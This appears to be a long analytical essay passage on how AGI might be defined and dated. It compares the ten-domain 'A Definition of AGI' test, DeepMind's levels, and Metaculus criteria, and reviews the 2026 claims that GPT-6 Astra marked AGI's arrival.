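*A Definition of AGI* proposes one of the most detailed tests. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published the paper with 32 co-authors in October 2025. The test scores AI systems from 0 to 100 percent against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, with AGI at 100.

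The group started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. For more than a century, researchers have given people many mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory arranges the results in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests for people now follow it.

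Hendrycks and his co-authors derived ten domains from the broad abilities and weighted each at 10 percent. The table shows the kind of task in each domain and the points out of ten that two OpenAI models earned.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
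| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that has to satisfy several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Describe a historical event without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
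| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain has parts with their own points. General knowledge has five parts worth two points each, including science. An AI earns a point for chemistry if it gets the top mark on the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. Biology works the same way, while physics requires two exams. Any two of these sciences earn the full two points. For common sense, the AI must exceed 85 percent on a set of questions about everyday physical situations and 80 percent on another about ordinary moral judgements, without using a search engine.

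The test awards no points for ability beyond that of a highly proficient adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the research-level proofs that AI produced in 2026 would not raise a later model's score. To score higher than GPT-5, a model has to improve where GPT-5 was weak, above all at learning new things and remembering them the next day.

In October 2025 the group thought a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 the project's *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no model released in between had an official score.

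The group specified tasks rather than a fixed set of questions so that people could grade a model themselves with the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition less likely to become outdated, but two careful graders could give the same model different scores. If one gives it 100 and the other gives it 98, they'll disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The test is much more precise than the phrase "well-educated adult", but it isn't yet a fully operational definition, which would lead any two observers to the same verdict.

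### Ninety percent or a hundred

Because all ten domains have equal weight, the score is a plain average. An AI with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage scores 9 × 10 + 0 = 90 percent. An AI that gets nine points out of ten in every domain also scores 90 percent, but the two would be very different to work with, because the first would forget every conversation it had.

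*A Definition of AGI* warns that a system could earn a high total score and still lack memory, a gap it compares to amnesia. It recommends publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

A pass mark of 90 percent can therefore give a very different date from a pass mark of 100. Suppose AI has full marks in nine domains by January 2027, but its score for memory storage stays at zero until January 2030 and then rises steadily to full marks in January 2032. AI would reach a pass mark of 90 percent in January 2027, 95 percent in January 2031 and 100 percent in January 2032.

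The official line of 100 represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, and many university graduates would probably miss a few points. Someone could reasonably argue for a lower line because people with gaps have general intelligence too. The group acknowledges that the weights are also a choice. If memory storage counted for 20 percent and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, the AI with amnesia would score 80 instead of 90, and GPT-5 would fall from 57 to about 51.

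### Levels instead of one line

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind responded to this problem by setting several thresholds. Their 2023 paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, sorts AI systems by how well they perform and how broad their abilities are.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
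| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

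The percentiles cover only people who have the relevant skill, so the comparison for English writing leaves out anyone who can't write English. To be rated at a given level, a general system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, though it can exceed that level on some. The team judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging overall.

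The levels are modeled on the standard ones for self-driving cars, which let engineers and lawmakers discuss partial automation without arguing about whether a car "really" drives itself. Rival definitions of AGI can likewise correspond to different levels. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional and suggest that Competent fits more existing definitions than any other level. They also settle questions that other definitions leave open. They do not require physical skills, and they count a demonstrated ability even if nobody has put it to use. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, since a company could use a very capable system only as a tool.

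Others have adopted the Competent level as their definition of "AGI", including *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow AGI. But that report describes the level as median human performance on most cognitive tasks, without the word "skilled". This sets a lower bar because, as Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*, employers don't fill most jobs with randomly chosen people.

The levels don't yet supply dates, because Morris and colleagues didn't list the tasks in the test or decide what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably not 100 percent, since people have gaps too. The table has two columns for breadth, narrow and general, so the date depends on where "general" begins. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also grades breadth, and one grade requires an AI to work successfully across the majority of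 human cognitive domains. That adds detail, but "majority" and "successfully" still need numbers.

### A scheme with numeric gates

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to measure progress towards AGI on a scale that runs from fixed scripts at level 0 to full AGI at level 4. The name comes from the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. An AI system moves up Chojecki's scale by meeting numeric thresholds on ten measures, including autonomy, memory, planning, physical skill and economic output. It must also improve itself fast enough and keep working when its surroundings change.

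The measure of generality shows how this works:

1. Testers sort the tasks into families, with at least five tasks in each.
2. A family counts as covered if the AI's average quality on it reaches a threshold that the testers fixed beforehand.
3. The raw score is the share of families covered. An AI that covers 17 out of 20 gets 0.85.
4. The testers rescale this between two anchors. The lower anchor is usually what a good existing system achieves, and the upper one might be the performance of a team of experts. With anchors at 0.5 and 0.9, the final score is (0.85 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), or about 0.88.

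The numbers make the procedure exact, but people choose them. If the testers set the upper anchor at 1.0 instead, the same AI scores 0.70, so the choice of anchor could decide whether it passes a gate at 0.8.

Chojecki also asks testers to report a confidence interval, which shows how much a score might vary with a different sample of tasks. If the gate is at 0.80 and an AI scores 0.81, give or take 0.03, nobody can be sure it has passed. A numeric gate can therefore leave some doubt about the date, which more testing can reduce. So far Chojecki has illustrated the scale with synthetic experiments, so the scale has not yet supplied a date.

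### All, most or average

Once testers have a list of tests, they need a rule for combining the results into one verdict. They can require an AI to pass all the tests, pass most of them, or reach a certain average score.

A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus requires one system to pass four tests. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten very different tasks and, as AGI Society reports, agreed to treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Hendrycks's group used an average.

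These rules can give different results for the same AI. The table applies them to four invented systems, each with a score out of 100 in ten domains. The pass mark in each domain and the required average are both 90, and "most" means eight of the ten domains.

| Invented system | Pass all | Pass most | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 in every domain | Yes | Yes | Yes (90) |
| 100 in nine, 0 in one | No | Yes | Yes (90) |
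| 90 in eight, 0 in two | No | Yes | No (72) |
| 100 in seven, 80 in three | No | No | Yes (94) |

With these pass marks, an AI that passes every test also satisfies the other two rules, so the "pass all" rule can never give an earlier date than they do. Either of the other two can be met first, depending on whether the AI has a few severe weaknesses or several mild ones.

The right rule depends on the purpose. An employer who needs to replace a whole person should worry about the weakest ability, because a lawyer who forgets her clients can't do the job, however well she argues. Someone interested in how much AI could contribute to the economy might prefer an average, since people can work around a machine's weaknesses. A "pass most" rule also allows for the possibility that one of the tests was bad.

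Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average because it lets brilliance in one domain make up for failure in another. He replaces it with a family of averages. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the average with exponent *p* is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores matter more. At *p* = 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. As *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, which amounts to "pass all". Fourati calculates the result for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages them. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 percent, his figure for its ordinary average, to 24 percent, and GPT-4's from 27 percent to 7 percent.

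The stricter averages depend heavily on the worst ability. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 percent, its ordinary average would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would jump from 16 percent to about 55. The 16 percent is partly an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth. If he had used one percent instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39 percent for the same abilities. He also points out that 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on a hard puzzle test, but there is no particular reason to expect percentages from different tests to match.

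The choice of rule would hardly matter if all of an AI's abilities improved together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied this by treating language models like people taking an intelligence test. On four common benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 92 percent of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, so a model that did well on one benchmark nearly always did well on the others. For models released from September 2024, the figure was 64 percent. That later group had only four models, so the drop is only suggestive. None of the benchmarks tested lasting memory. If the drop is real, the choice of rule has become more important just as people have begun to argue about AGI.

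### Who chooses the tasks and the people

Even if a test gives an exact date, a critic can ask why that test matters. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies four things: the set of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, how to measure performance, and how much computing power, time and other resources the AI may use. An AI can be general under one specification and not another. In Majumdar's view, the term "human-level" doesn't help, because people differ enormously in their abilities, education and tools, and being human doesn't imply a standard list of tasks.

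Defenders of stipulation can agree with nearly all of this. Majumdar mainly objects to the unqualified claim that a system is AGI, and a good stipulation includes exactly the four things he asks for. But his argument rules out presenting one specification as the only correct one.

Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict. Suppose the pass mark is 95 percent of tasks and an AI passes 95.5 percent. If the testers replace one percent of the tasks, all of which it had passed, with tasks it fails, its score drops to 94.5 percent and it no longer counts as AGI. An AI that had passed 99 percent would still pass after the same change. This suggests waiting until a system is well past the pass mark before declaring AGI, which would give a later date that is less likely to be overturned. A wide margin offers less protection if the testers change every task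 slightly, for example by rewording all the questions, since an AI that depends on familiar wording might then fail many of them.

According to Majumdar, no computer program can examine every possible AI and always judge correctly whether it is AGI in his sense, because that depends on how the AI behaves in situations nobody has tried. People can avoid this problem by defining AGI as passing a particular finite set of tests, which anyone can check, but they then lose any guarantee about untested tasks. Morris and colleagues think this is tolerable, because after enough varied testing the remaining failures will be too unusual to matter in practice. That seems reasonable for many purposes, though an unusual failure could still matter a great deal in an AI that runs a power grid.

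The computer scientist Toby Walsh is more pessimistic. He told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. If he means one puzzle or one kind of task, the ten-domain approach is already based on that premise. But a broader set of tests involves more choices that people can disagree about.

### Training for the test

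Once a test carries prestige or money, companies have a reason to train for it. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that some companies raise their results by training on material very similar to the tests, and recommends rewording the questions or using new ones of the same kind. Krakauer notes that this feedback loop, in which a test influences how the next test-takers are designed, is largely absent from the testing of people.

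Changing the tasks is the obvious remedy, but it makes the date less stable. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks, and Chojecki would alter websites and software during testing to see whether the AI can cope. If the new tasks are harder than the old ones, an AI that would have passed in March may fail in June, and a company could fairly complain that the testers had raised the standard.

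A better solution is to fix the procedure and keep the questions secret. Driving tests work in a similar way, as the candidate doesn't know the exact route but the standard stays roughly the same from week to week. For AGI, an organisation could publish the types of task and the pass marks in advance, then write the questions only after the company has finished training the model. The organisation would still have to show that each new set was about as difficult as the last.

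The rules also have to specify what help the AI may have. A model with no lasting memory can keep notes in a file and look them up the next day. Hendrycks's group thinks such workarounds hide a weakness and warns that they can mislead people about when AGI will arrive. An employer may not care, just as she wouldn't object to an assistant who keeps a diary. Astra's two very different scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 came from a similar choice about what its software could carry forward.

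### Who has to accept the date

Even an excellent test settles the date only for people who agree to use it. In August 2025, for example, the research and advisory firm Forrester published criteria for four stages of AGI and forecast that the first would arrive between 2026 and 2030. In September 2026, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, it compared Astra with those criteria and announced that the first stage had arrived.

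Forrester did much of what supporters of stipulation recommend. It wrote down its definition 13 months in advance and explained its verdict criterion by criterion. Yet its announcement did not settle the debate for anyone else. One reason is that the first stage in Forrester's definition requires an AI to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. The definition in OpenAI's charter requires high autonomy, so someone who uses it has no reason to accept Forrester's date. Forrester also judged the results itself, without numeric pass marks, and found that Astra had only just met two of its three main criteria.

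Marcus had complained that Huang was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". A defender of stipulation can reply that some organisations have the authority to make a rule, within limits. The Air Force could decide who received its astronaut wings. The sponsor of a prize can decide what wins it, and two companies can write a test into a contract or, as OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2025, leave the verdict to an independent expert panel. In each case the date matters to the people the rule covers, and others can ignore it. No organisation has such authority over the word "AGI" in general.

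### A procedure for judging definitions

Aguilera Briones takes up this question of authority in a framework published in June 2026. It offers a procedure for deciding whether a proposed definition is suitable for public use, but no new definition of its own. The procedure is meant for governments and other institutions that would have to rely on definitions written elsewhere.

In the first part of the procedure, the user rates the definition on five criteria and identifies its hidden choices, such as which people and tasks it uses for comparison. In the second, the user investigates who wrote the definition, who would gain from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it and who may revise it. A regulator should treat a company's definition with the same caution as a safety standard written by the firm it governs, although the definition isn't wrong merely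 because the company would profit from meeting it.

Aguilera Briones tried the procedure on the strong claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he found that only definitions based on task performance could support the claim. The ten-domain test, Google DeepMind's levels and definitions based on learning efficiency did not. He could not reach a verdict under definitions based on economic value because he lacked evidence about how much human labour AI could replace. He also included the view that "AGI" is too empty a term to warrant a yes-or-no answer.

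This procedure responds fairly well to the complaint that someone has to choose the tasks, because whoever chooses them must state and defend the choice, and outsiders can challenge it. Its protection against training for the test is weaker and depends on how good the outside verification is. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration alone, and he says that other people must apply the framework independently before anyone can call it validated. Two governments could follow the procedure carefully and still adopt different definitions, because they want the definition for different purposes. Each would then have a date that it could defend to its own citizens, and the dates might be years apart.

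## The view that AGI is already here, whatever the date

Some people think AGI already exists and that the exact date it arrived hardly matters. They compare today's AI with clear cases of general intelligence, especially humans, and conclude that it is generally intelligent too, without waiting for an agreed definition or for a machine to pass a chosen test. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the best-known case for this view in *Nature* in February 2026. Their fields include philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science.

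### Judging machines as we judge people

Chen and his co-authors start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They concede, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, that general intelligence has no bright-line test and that any exact threshold "is inevitably arbitrary". But they think people can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

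Chen and his co-authors next argue that machines' understanding should be judged the same way people judge one another's. People can't look inside one another's heads, so they infer understanding from how someone talks, behaves and solves problems, and they grow more confident as the evidence builds up.

Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, writes that the four think a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every subject, working like a human brain or surpassing human ability. No individual person is perfect or masters every subject. People also can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, and nobody thinks less of human intelligence for that.

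The four then sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what the Turing test requires. The second includes gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They judge that the leading language models have reached the first two tiers. For the first tier, other researchers at the University of California San Diego reported in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

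Chen summarises the conclusion as a conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." One way to avoid concluding that LLMs have general intelligence is to deny that people have it. Chen and three co-authors consider that view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

### What the argument leaves out of intelligence

Most objections are that language models lack something people have. The usual reply is that intelligence doesn't depend on it. The table gives five of these replies, with answers that philosophers and other readers posted under the Daily Nous article.

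| What models are said to lack | Reply in *Nature* | Readers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| A body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | Hawking still had a body, and he acted on his own goals |
| Goals of their own | An oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent | General intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations |
| Reliability | People have false memories too, and state them confidently | A human expert can often tell you where her knowledge is weak |
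| Quick learning | A chess master who took ten years to train plays as well as one who took one | Infants need so little data that they probably learn in a different way |
| A model of the world | A system has one if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances | Correct predictions may not amount to understanding |

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour. A machine that looked up its answers in a table listing a good reply to every possible typed conversation would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table would be too large to build, but Maudlin's point is that intelligence can't consist of good output.

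This objection weakens a claim about minds more than a claim about performance. If AGI means a machine that can do the tasks, a giant look-up table would qualify. Maudlin's second point is harder to answer. A shopper can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but she should look more closely if she knows that many people are making convincing imitations. Similarly, knowing how a machine came about should affect what we infer from its behaviour. There is also a practical reason to agree. AI capabilities are uneven, so one impressive result reveals less about an AI's other abilities than it would about a person's. Equal treatment may therefore mean holding people and machines to the same standard of ability while testing the machines more widely.

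Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that the definition seems to shift. Chen and his co-authors define AGI by the tasks people can do, but they respond to critics who mention tasks that involve a body by calling that requirement biased towards humans.

Each of these replies removes a requirement, which makes the date of AGI earlier. Restoring autonomy would bring the definition closer to the one in OpenAI's charter, and restoring quick learning would bring it closer to Chollet's. The four also reject profitability as a standard, because they regard it as a possible result of general intelligence rather than part of it. They defend their looser definition openly, and they make a good case that AGI exists under one reasonable definition. But a government worried about unemployment still has reason to care about autonomy, whether or not autonomy is part of intelligence.

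*Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply on a blog, objects to equating "general intelligence" with "AGI", a term people adopted for something beyond ordinary AI. It describes human-level intelligence as a loose collection of related abilities, so that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. Altman had made a similar distinction in August 2025. According to The Star's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates* (2025), he called GPT-5 "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" but did not call it AGI, because it didn't keep learning after its release. The argument in *Nature* counts any artificial system that is generally intelligent as AGI already.

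### Earlier arrivals

AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made this claim in 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the leading models of the time to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which made it general in a way earlier calculating machines were not. They thought AI had likewise achieved generality, and that people decades later would recognise the models of 2023 as the first true AGI.

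The economist Tyler Cowen went further and suggested a day, asking on his blog, Marginal Revolution, whether April 16, 2025, when OpenAI released o3, was "AGI day". He thought o3 was AGI and invited doubters to ask it many questions, then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He relied on his own impression rather than a benchmark. OpenAI had shown results from an earlier version of o3 in December 2024, so Cowen's date marks when the public could try the model rather than when the ability first appeared.

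In March 2026 Jensen Huang made a similar claim on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman had proposed counting an AI as AGI if it could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answered that AGI had been achieved, but noted that Fridman hadn't said the company must last. He said an AI agent might create an app that briefly became hugely popular and then went out of business. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

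Huang's standard is much looser than the charter's. It requires only one success, which could be lucky. The AI doesn't have to keep doing that kind of work or be able to do most other kinds, including Huang's own job. His standard is also looser than the one in the *Nature* article, which requires competence in many fields.

### September 2026

Fortune (2025) reported that Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" in the summer of 2025. He was blunter in an interview for the Sources podcast, where he called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Sources' *Trailer* announced the interview for September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Yet Altman also used the term himself at a preview of Astra for important customers. Axios (2026) reported that he expected the model to invent new things that mattered, and called that "a very AGI-like thing".

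In his interview with Stratechery before the release, Brockman recalled that OpenAI had at first expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and said "it hasn't played out like that at all". Asked whether AGI would have to learn continuously, he replied that it had to learn and adapt, but could do so by writing notes to itself. Altman had found continuous learning missing in GPT-5. It was easier to supply a year later, partly because Brockman would accept notes as a way of supplying it. Forrester found that Astra could teach itself within a single session.

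OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on Thursday, September 3. At the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report that Siegler quotes. He said it had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He expected that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI "about this time". He added that "it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He said, "I do think we're there" (The Verge, quoted by NDTV), and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

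These remarks range from a guess about future opinion to a statement of personal belief, and journalists emphasised different ones. Fried wrote that people could eventually see Astra as the arrival of AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Brockman had told reporters Astra qualified as AGI. OpenAI's launch page did not declare that Astra was AGI. Goldstuck observed in *AI is now superior to humans* that the page came closest to implying it by citing a benchmark with "AGI" in its name.

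By Monday, September 7, Huang had written on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra's release. He had told Fridman that AGI had already been achieved in March, so the two claims conflict unless he changed his definition. Nvidia sells OpenAI many of its chips, so he had a commercial reason to praise the model.

### What the critics disputed

While Marcus's complaint about "corporate fiat" concerned who gets to decide, Toby Walsh disputed the facts. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

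Walsh would probably win his challenge, but he needs only one failure to win, and the argument in *Nature* allows for some. Chen and his co-authors require a machine to do almost all human cognitive tasks, and they expect its weaknesses to look strange to us. Walsh's challenge would be a stronger objection to their view if the machine failed at many tasks, or at tasks that people need every day. To settle that, someone would have to survey a child's abilities systematically, since one example would prove little.

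Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised the definitions of AGI. She asked why economic value, which depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, should determine whether a machine is intelligent. She also said that a high benchmark score can't by itself show that a system has entered a fundamentally different category of intelligence. She doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to withhold judgement, but it doesn't show that AGI is still to come.

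Other critics asked why OpenAI had not offered more relevant evidence. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials left out one of the company's own tests of economic work. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, this was GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations and comes closer than OpenAI's other tests to the charter's definition. The blog grants that a high score would not have proved AGI and that a missing score doesn't disprove it. Goldstuck suggested that OpenAI could simply have let Astra run the briefing and take the reporters' questions.

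In an interview before Astra, transcribed by Versolexis, Brockman himself described a more demanding standard. He expected AGI within a couple of years and said it would still be jagged but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of multistep office work that Business Standard describes. Unless that test is unusually hard, Astra had not yet met Brockman's standard.

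### Knowing that AGI is here without knowing when it came

Even if Chen and his co-authors are right that AGI exists, that doesn't give us a date for its arrival, because people can know that something has changed without knowing when. French developed from Latin, and nobody confuses the two today, but there was no first day of French. In 813, bishops meeting at Tours told the clergy to translate their sermons into everyday speech so that everyone could understand them. Historians treat this as evidence that the spoken language had already moved a long way from Latin, not as the day the change happened.

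Brockman's welcome could be similar evidence. If he was right, AGI existed by September 3, 2026, and may have existed for some time.

A traveller who falls asleep on a train and wakes up in another country also knows that she has crossed a border without knowing when, though she could find the exact time in the railway's records. AGI would be like this if everyone used one precise definition and a company hadn't run the test soon enough. But if any exact threshold is arbitrary, as the four say, AGI is more like French, and there is no exact day to find in any record.

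Clear cases can at least narrow the period. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, often wrote stories that became incoherent, and hardly anyone would call it AGI. If the best models of February 2026 clearly were AGI, then AGI arrived at some point in the seven years between. Someone who requires gold-medal mathematics can narrow the period to July 2025 or later, because AI first reached that level at that month's International Mathematical Olympiad. Once only borderline models remain, testing them further does not narrow the period.

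People who agree that AGI is here still disagree about which models count. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accepted the models of 2023, and Cowen chose one from April 2025. In August 2025 Altman declined to call a later, stronger model AGI, and Brockman then pointed to one from September 2026. The earliest and latest candidates for the first AGI are about three years apart. One can therefore hold both that AGI is already here and that it did not arrive on a single day, and the concession in *Nature* about arbitrary thresholds supports both views.

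For supervaluationists, AGI is here only once AI meets every reasonable definition. To persuade them, Chen and his co-authors would have to show that the charter's definition, for example, is unreasonable, not just that their own is better suited to discussing intelligence.

### An era instead of a day

Brockman spoke of an era, which sounds safer than naming a day because people expect eras to begin gradually. Historians often date the start of the Middle Ages to 476, when a general deposed the last western Roman emperor, but nobody thinks society became medieval overnight.

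The AGI era presumably has a beginning but no planned end. If so, "we are in the AGI era" becomes true at the same time as "AGI has been reached", when AI first meets the speaker's definition. Someone who rejects the second sentence therefore has no reason to accept the first, and asking when the era began is the same as asking when AGI was reached.

A period with a start and an end, such as "the 2020s", can accommodate some disagreement about the date. It is correct for every reasonable definition if all the crossing dates fall inside it, so it must be at least as long as the spread between the first and last of them. A spread shorter than a decade can still straddle two decades. If the first crossing date is equally likely to fall anywhere in a decade, a spread of *s* years fits within that decade with probability 1 − *s*/10, which is 80 percent for two years and 20 percent for eight. In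 the earlier invented example, where AI meets the definitions between 2025 and 2033, "AGI arrived in the 2020s" would be wrong by the strictest definition.

Longer periods are also less informative. Hardly anyone would dispute that AGI will arrive in the third millennium, if it arrives at all, but nobody could plan around that. Tech Trenches complains that OpenAI has moved "from a claim you could test to a mood you cannot". The complaint is fair when applied to Brockman's welcome, since he didn't say what would show that the AGI era had not begun.

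His remark about looking back is easier to check, because in 2028 someone could ask historians and AI researchers when AGI was created and see whether most choose the autumn of 2026. Altman predicted in 2024 that most people looking back would not agree on when AI hit the milestone, so at most one of the two is likely to be right. Siegler doubts that Astra will turn out to be the moment and suspects there may be no such moment outside films.

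Later observers could agree on a date without having discovered it. They would know more than people do now about what each model could do, especially if companies opened their records. But they might also choose Astra because its release was memorable, or because "AGI" had by then come to mean whatever Astra could do.

The history of the computer, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use as their model, suggests another outcome. People still argue about which machine was the first computer, although historians can date the individual achievements fairly well because they describe each one separately. Konrad Zuse's Z3, a programmable machine built from telephone relays, was running in Berlin in 1941. ENIAC, which was electronic, began operating in 1945, and a machine in Manchester first ran a program stored in its own electronic memory on June 21, 1948.

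## How far apart the definitions have come true

Historians can date the early computers one by one because each machine did something specific. People can date progress towards AGI the same way, by finding the first system that met each of the best-known tests and definitions. The table shows the results as of early December 2026.

| Test or definition | What the machine has to do | First met | System, or present state |
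|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass for a person in typed conversation | March 2025 | GPT-4.5 |
| Informal definition defended in *Nature* | Do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can | By February 2026, if its defenders are right | The leading language models of the time |
| Forrester's first stage of AGI | Work effectively in one domain under close supervision | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, in Forrester's own judgement |
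| Metaculus's "weakly general AI" | Pass four tests with a single system | Not by February 2026 | Three models had passed one test each, by one count |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Do at least eight of the ten | Unmet | Their bet runs to the end of 2027 |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Score 100 percent across ten mental domains | Unmet | GPT-5's 57 percent is the highest official score |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Unmet on public evidence | Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI |
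| Nilsson's employment test | Do ordinary human jobs acceptably | Unmet for most jobs | Nilsson proposed a rising fraction, with no agreed pass mark |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's kitchen | No recognised pass | Requires a robot |

Even the Turing test date depends on how the test was run. The judges in San Diego had five minutes for each round, and the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person. Alan Turing's 1950 prediction also assumed five minutes of questioning, but an experienced judge with an hour would be much harder to fool.

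In late 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on the ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of them by the deadline, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. A panel of judges will decide. Some of the tasks are far beyond most people, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. That may already be out of date, because one task is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof. The panel would have to decide whether one proof, however difficult, is enough.

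The coffee test will probably be among the last to be passed. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* notes that most of the field has moved to definitions that leave out such physical jobs. Under the older meaning, which includes them, AGI has not yet been reached.

### Four tests for one machine

The public forecasting site Metaculus has the most instructive case because its question combines several tests and spells out the conditions for passing. Anthony (2020) opened the question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, to forecasters in January 2020. An early Metaculus version had the same purpose but was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The site later replaced "artificial general intelligence" with "weakly general AI", so an achievement that would once have counted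 there as AGI would now count as a weak form of it.

The early version requires one system to do four things, all of which a typical college-educated person can do easily:

- It must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots that converse by text.
- It must score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. The questions turn on what a pronoun refers to. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, for example, a reader needs common sense to know that "it" is the trophy.
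- It must reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It has to work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the picture on the screen and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

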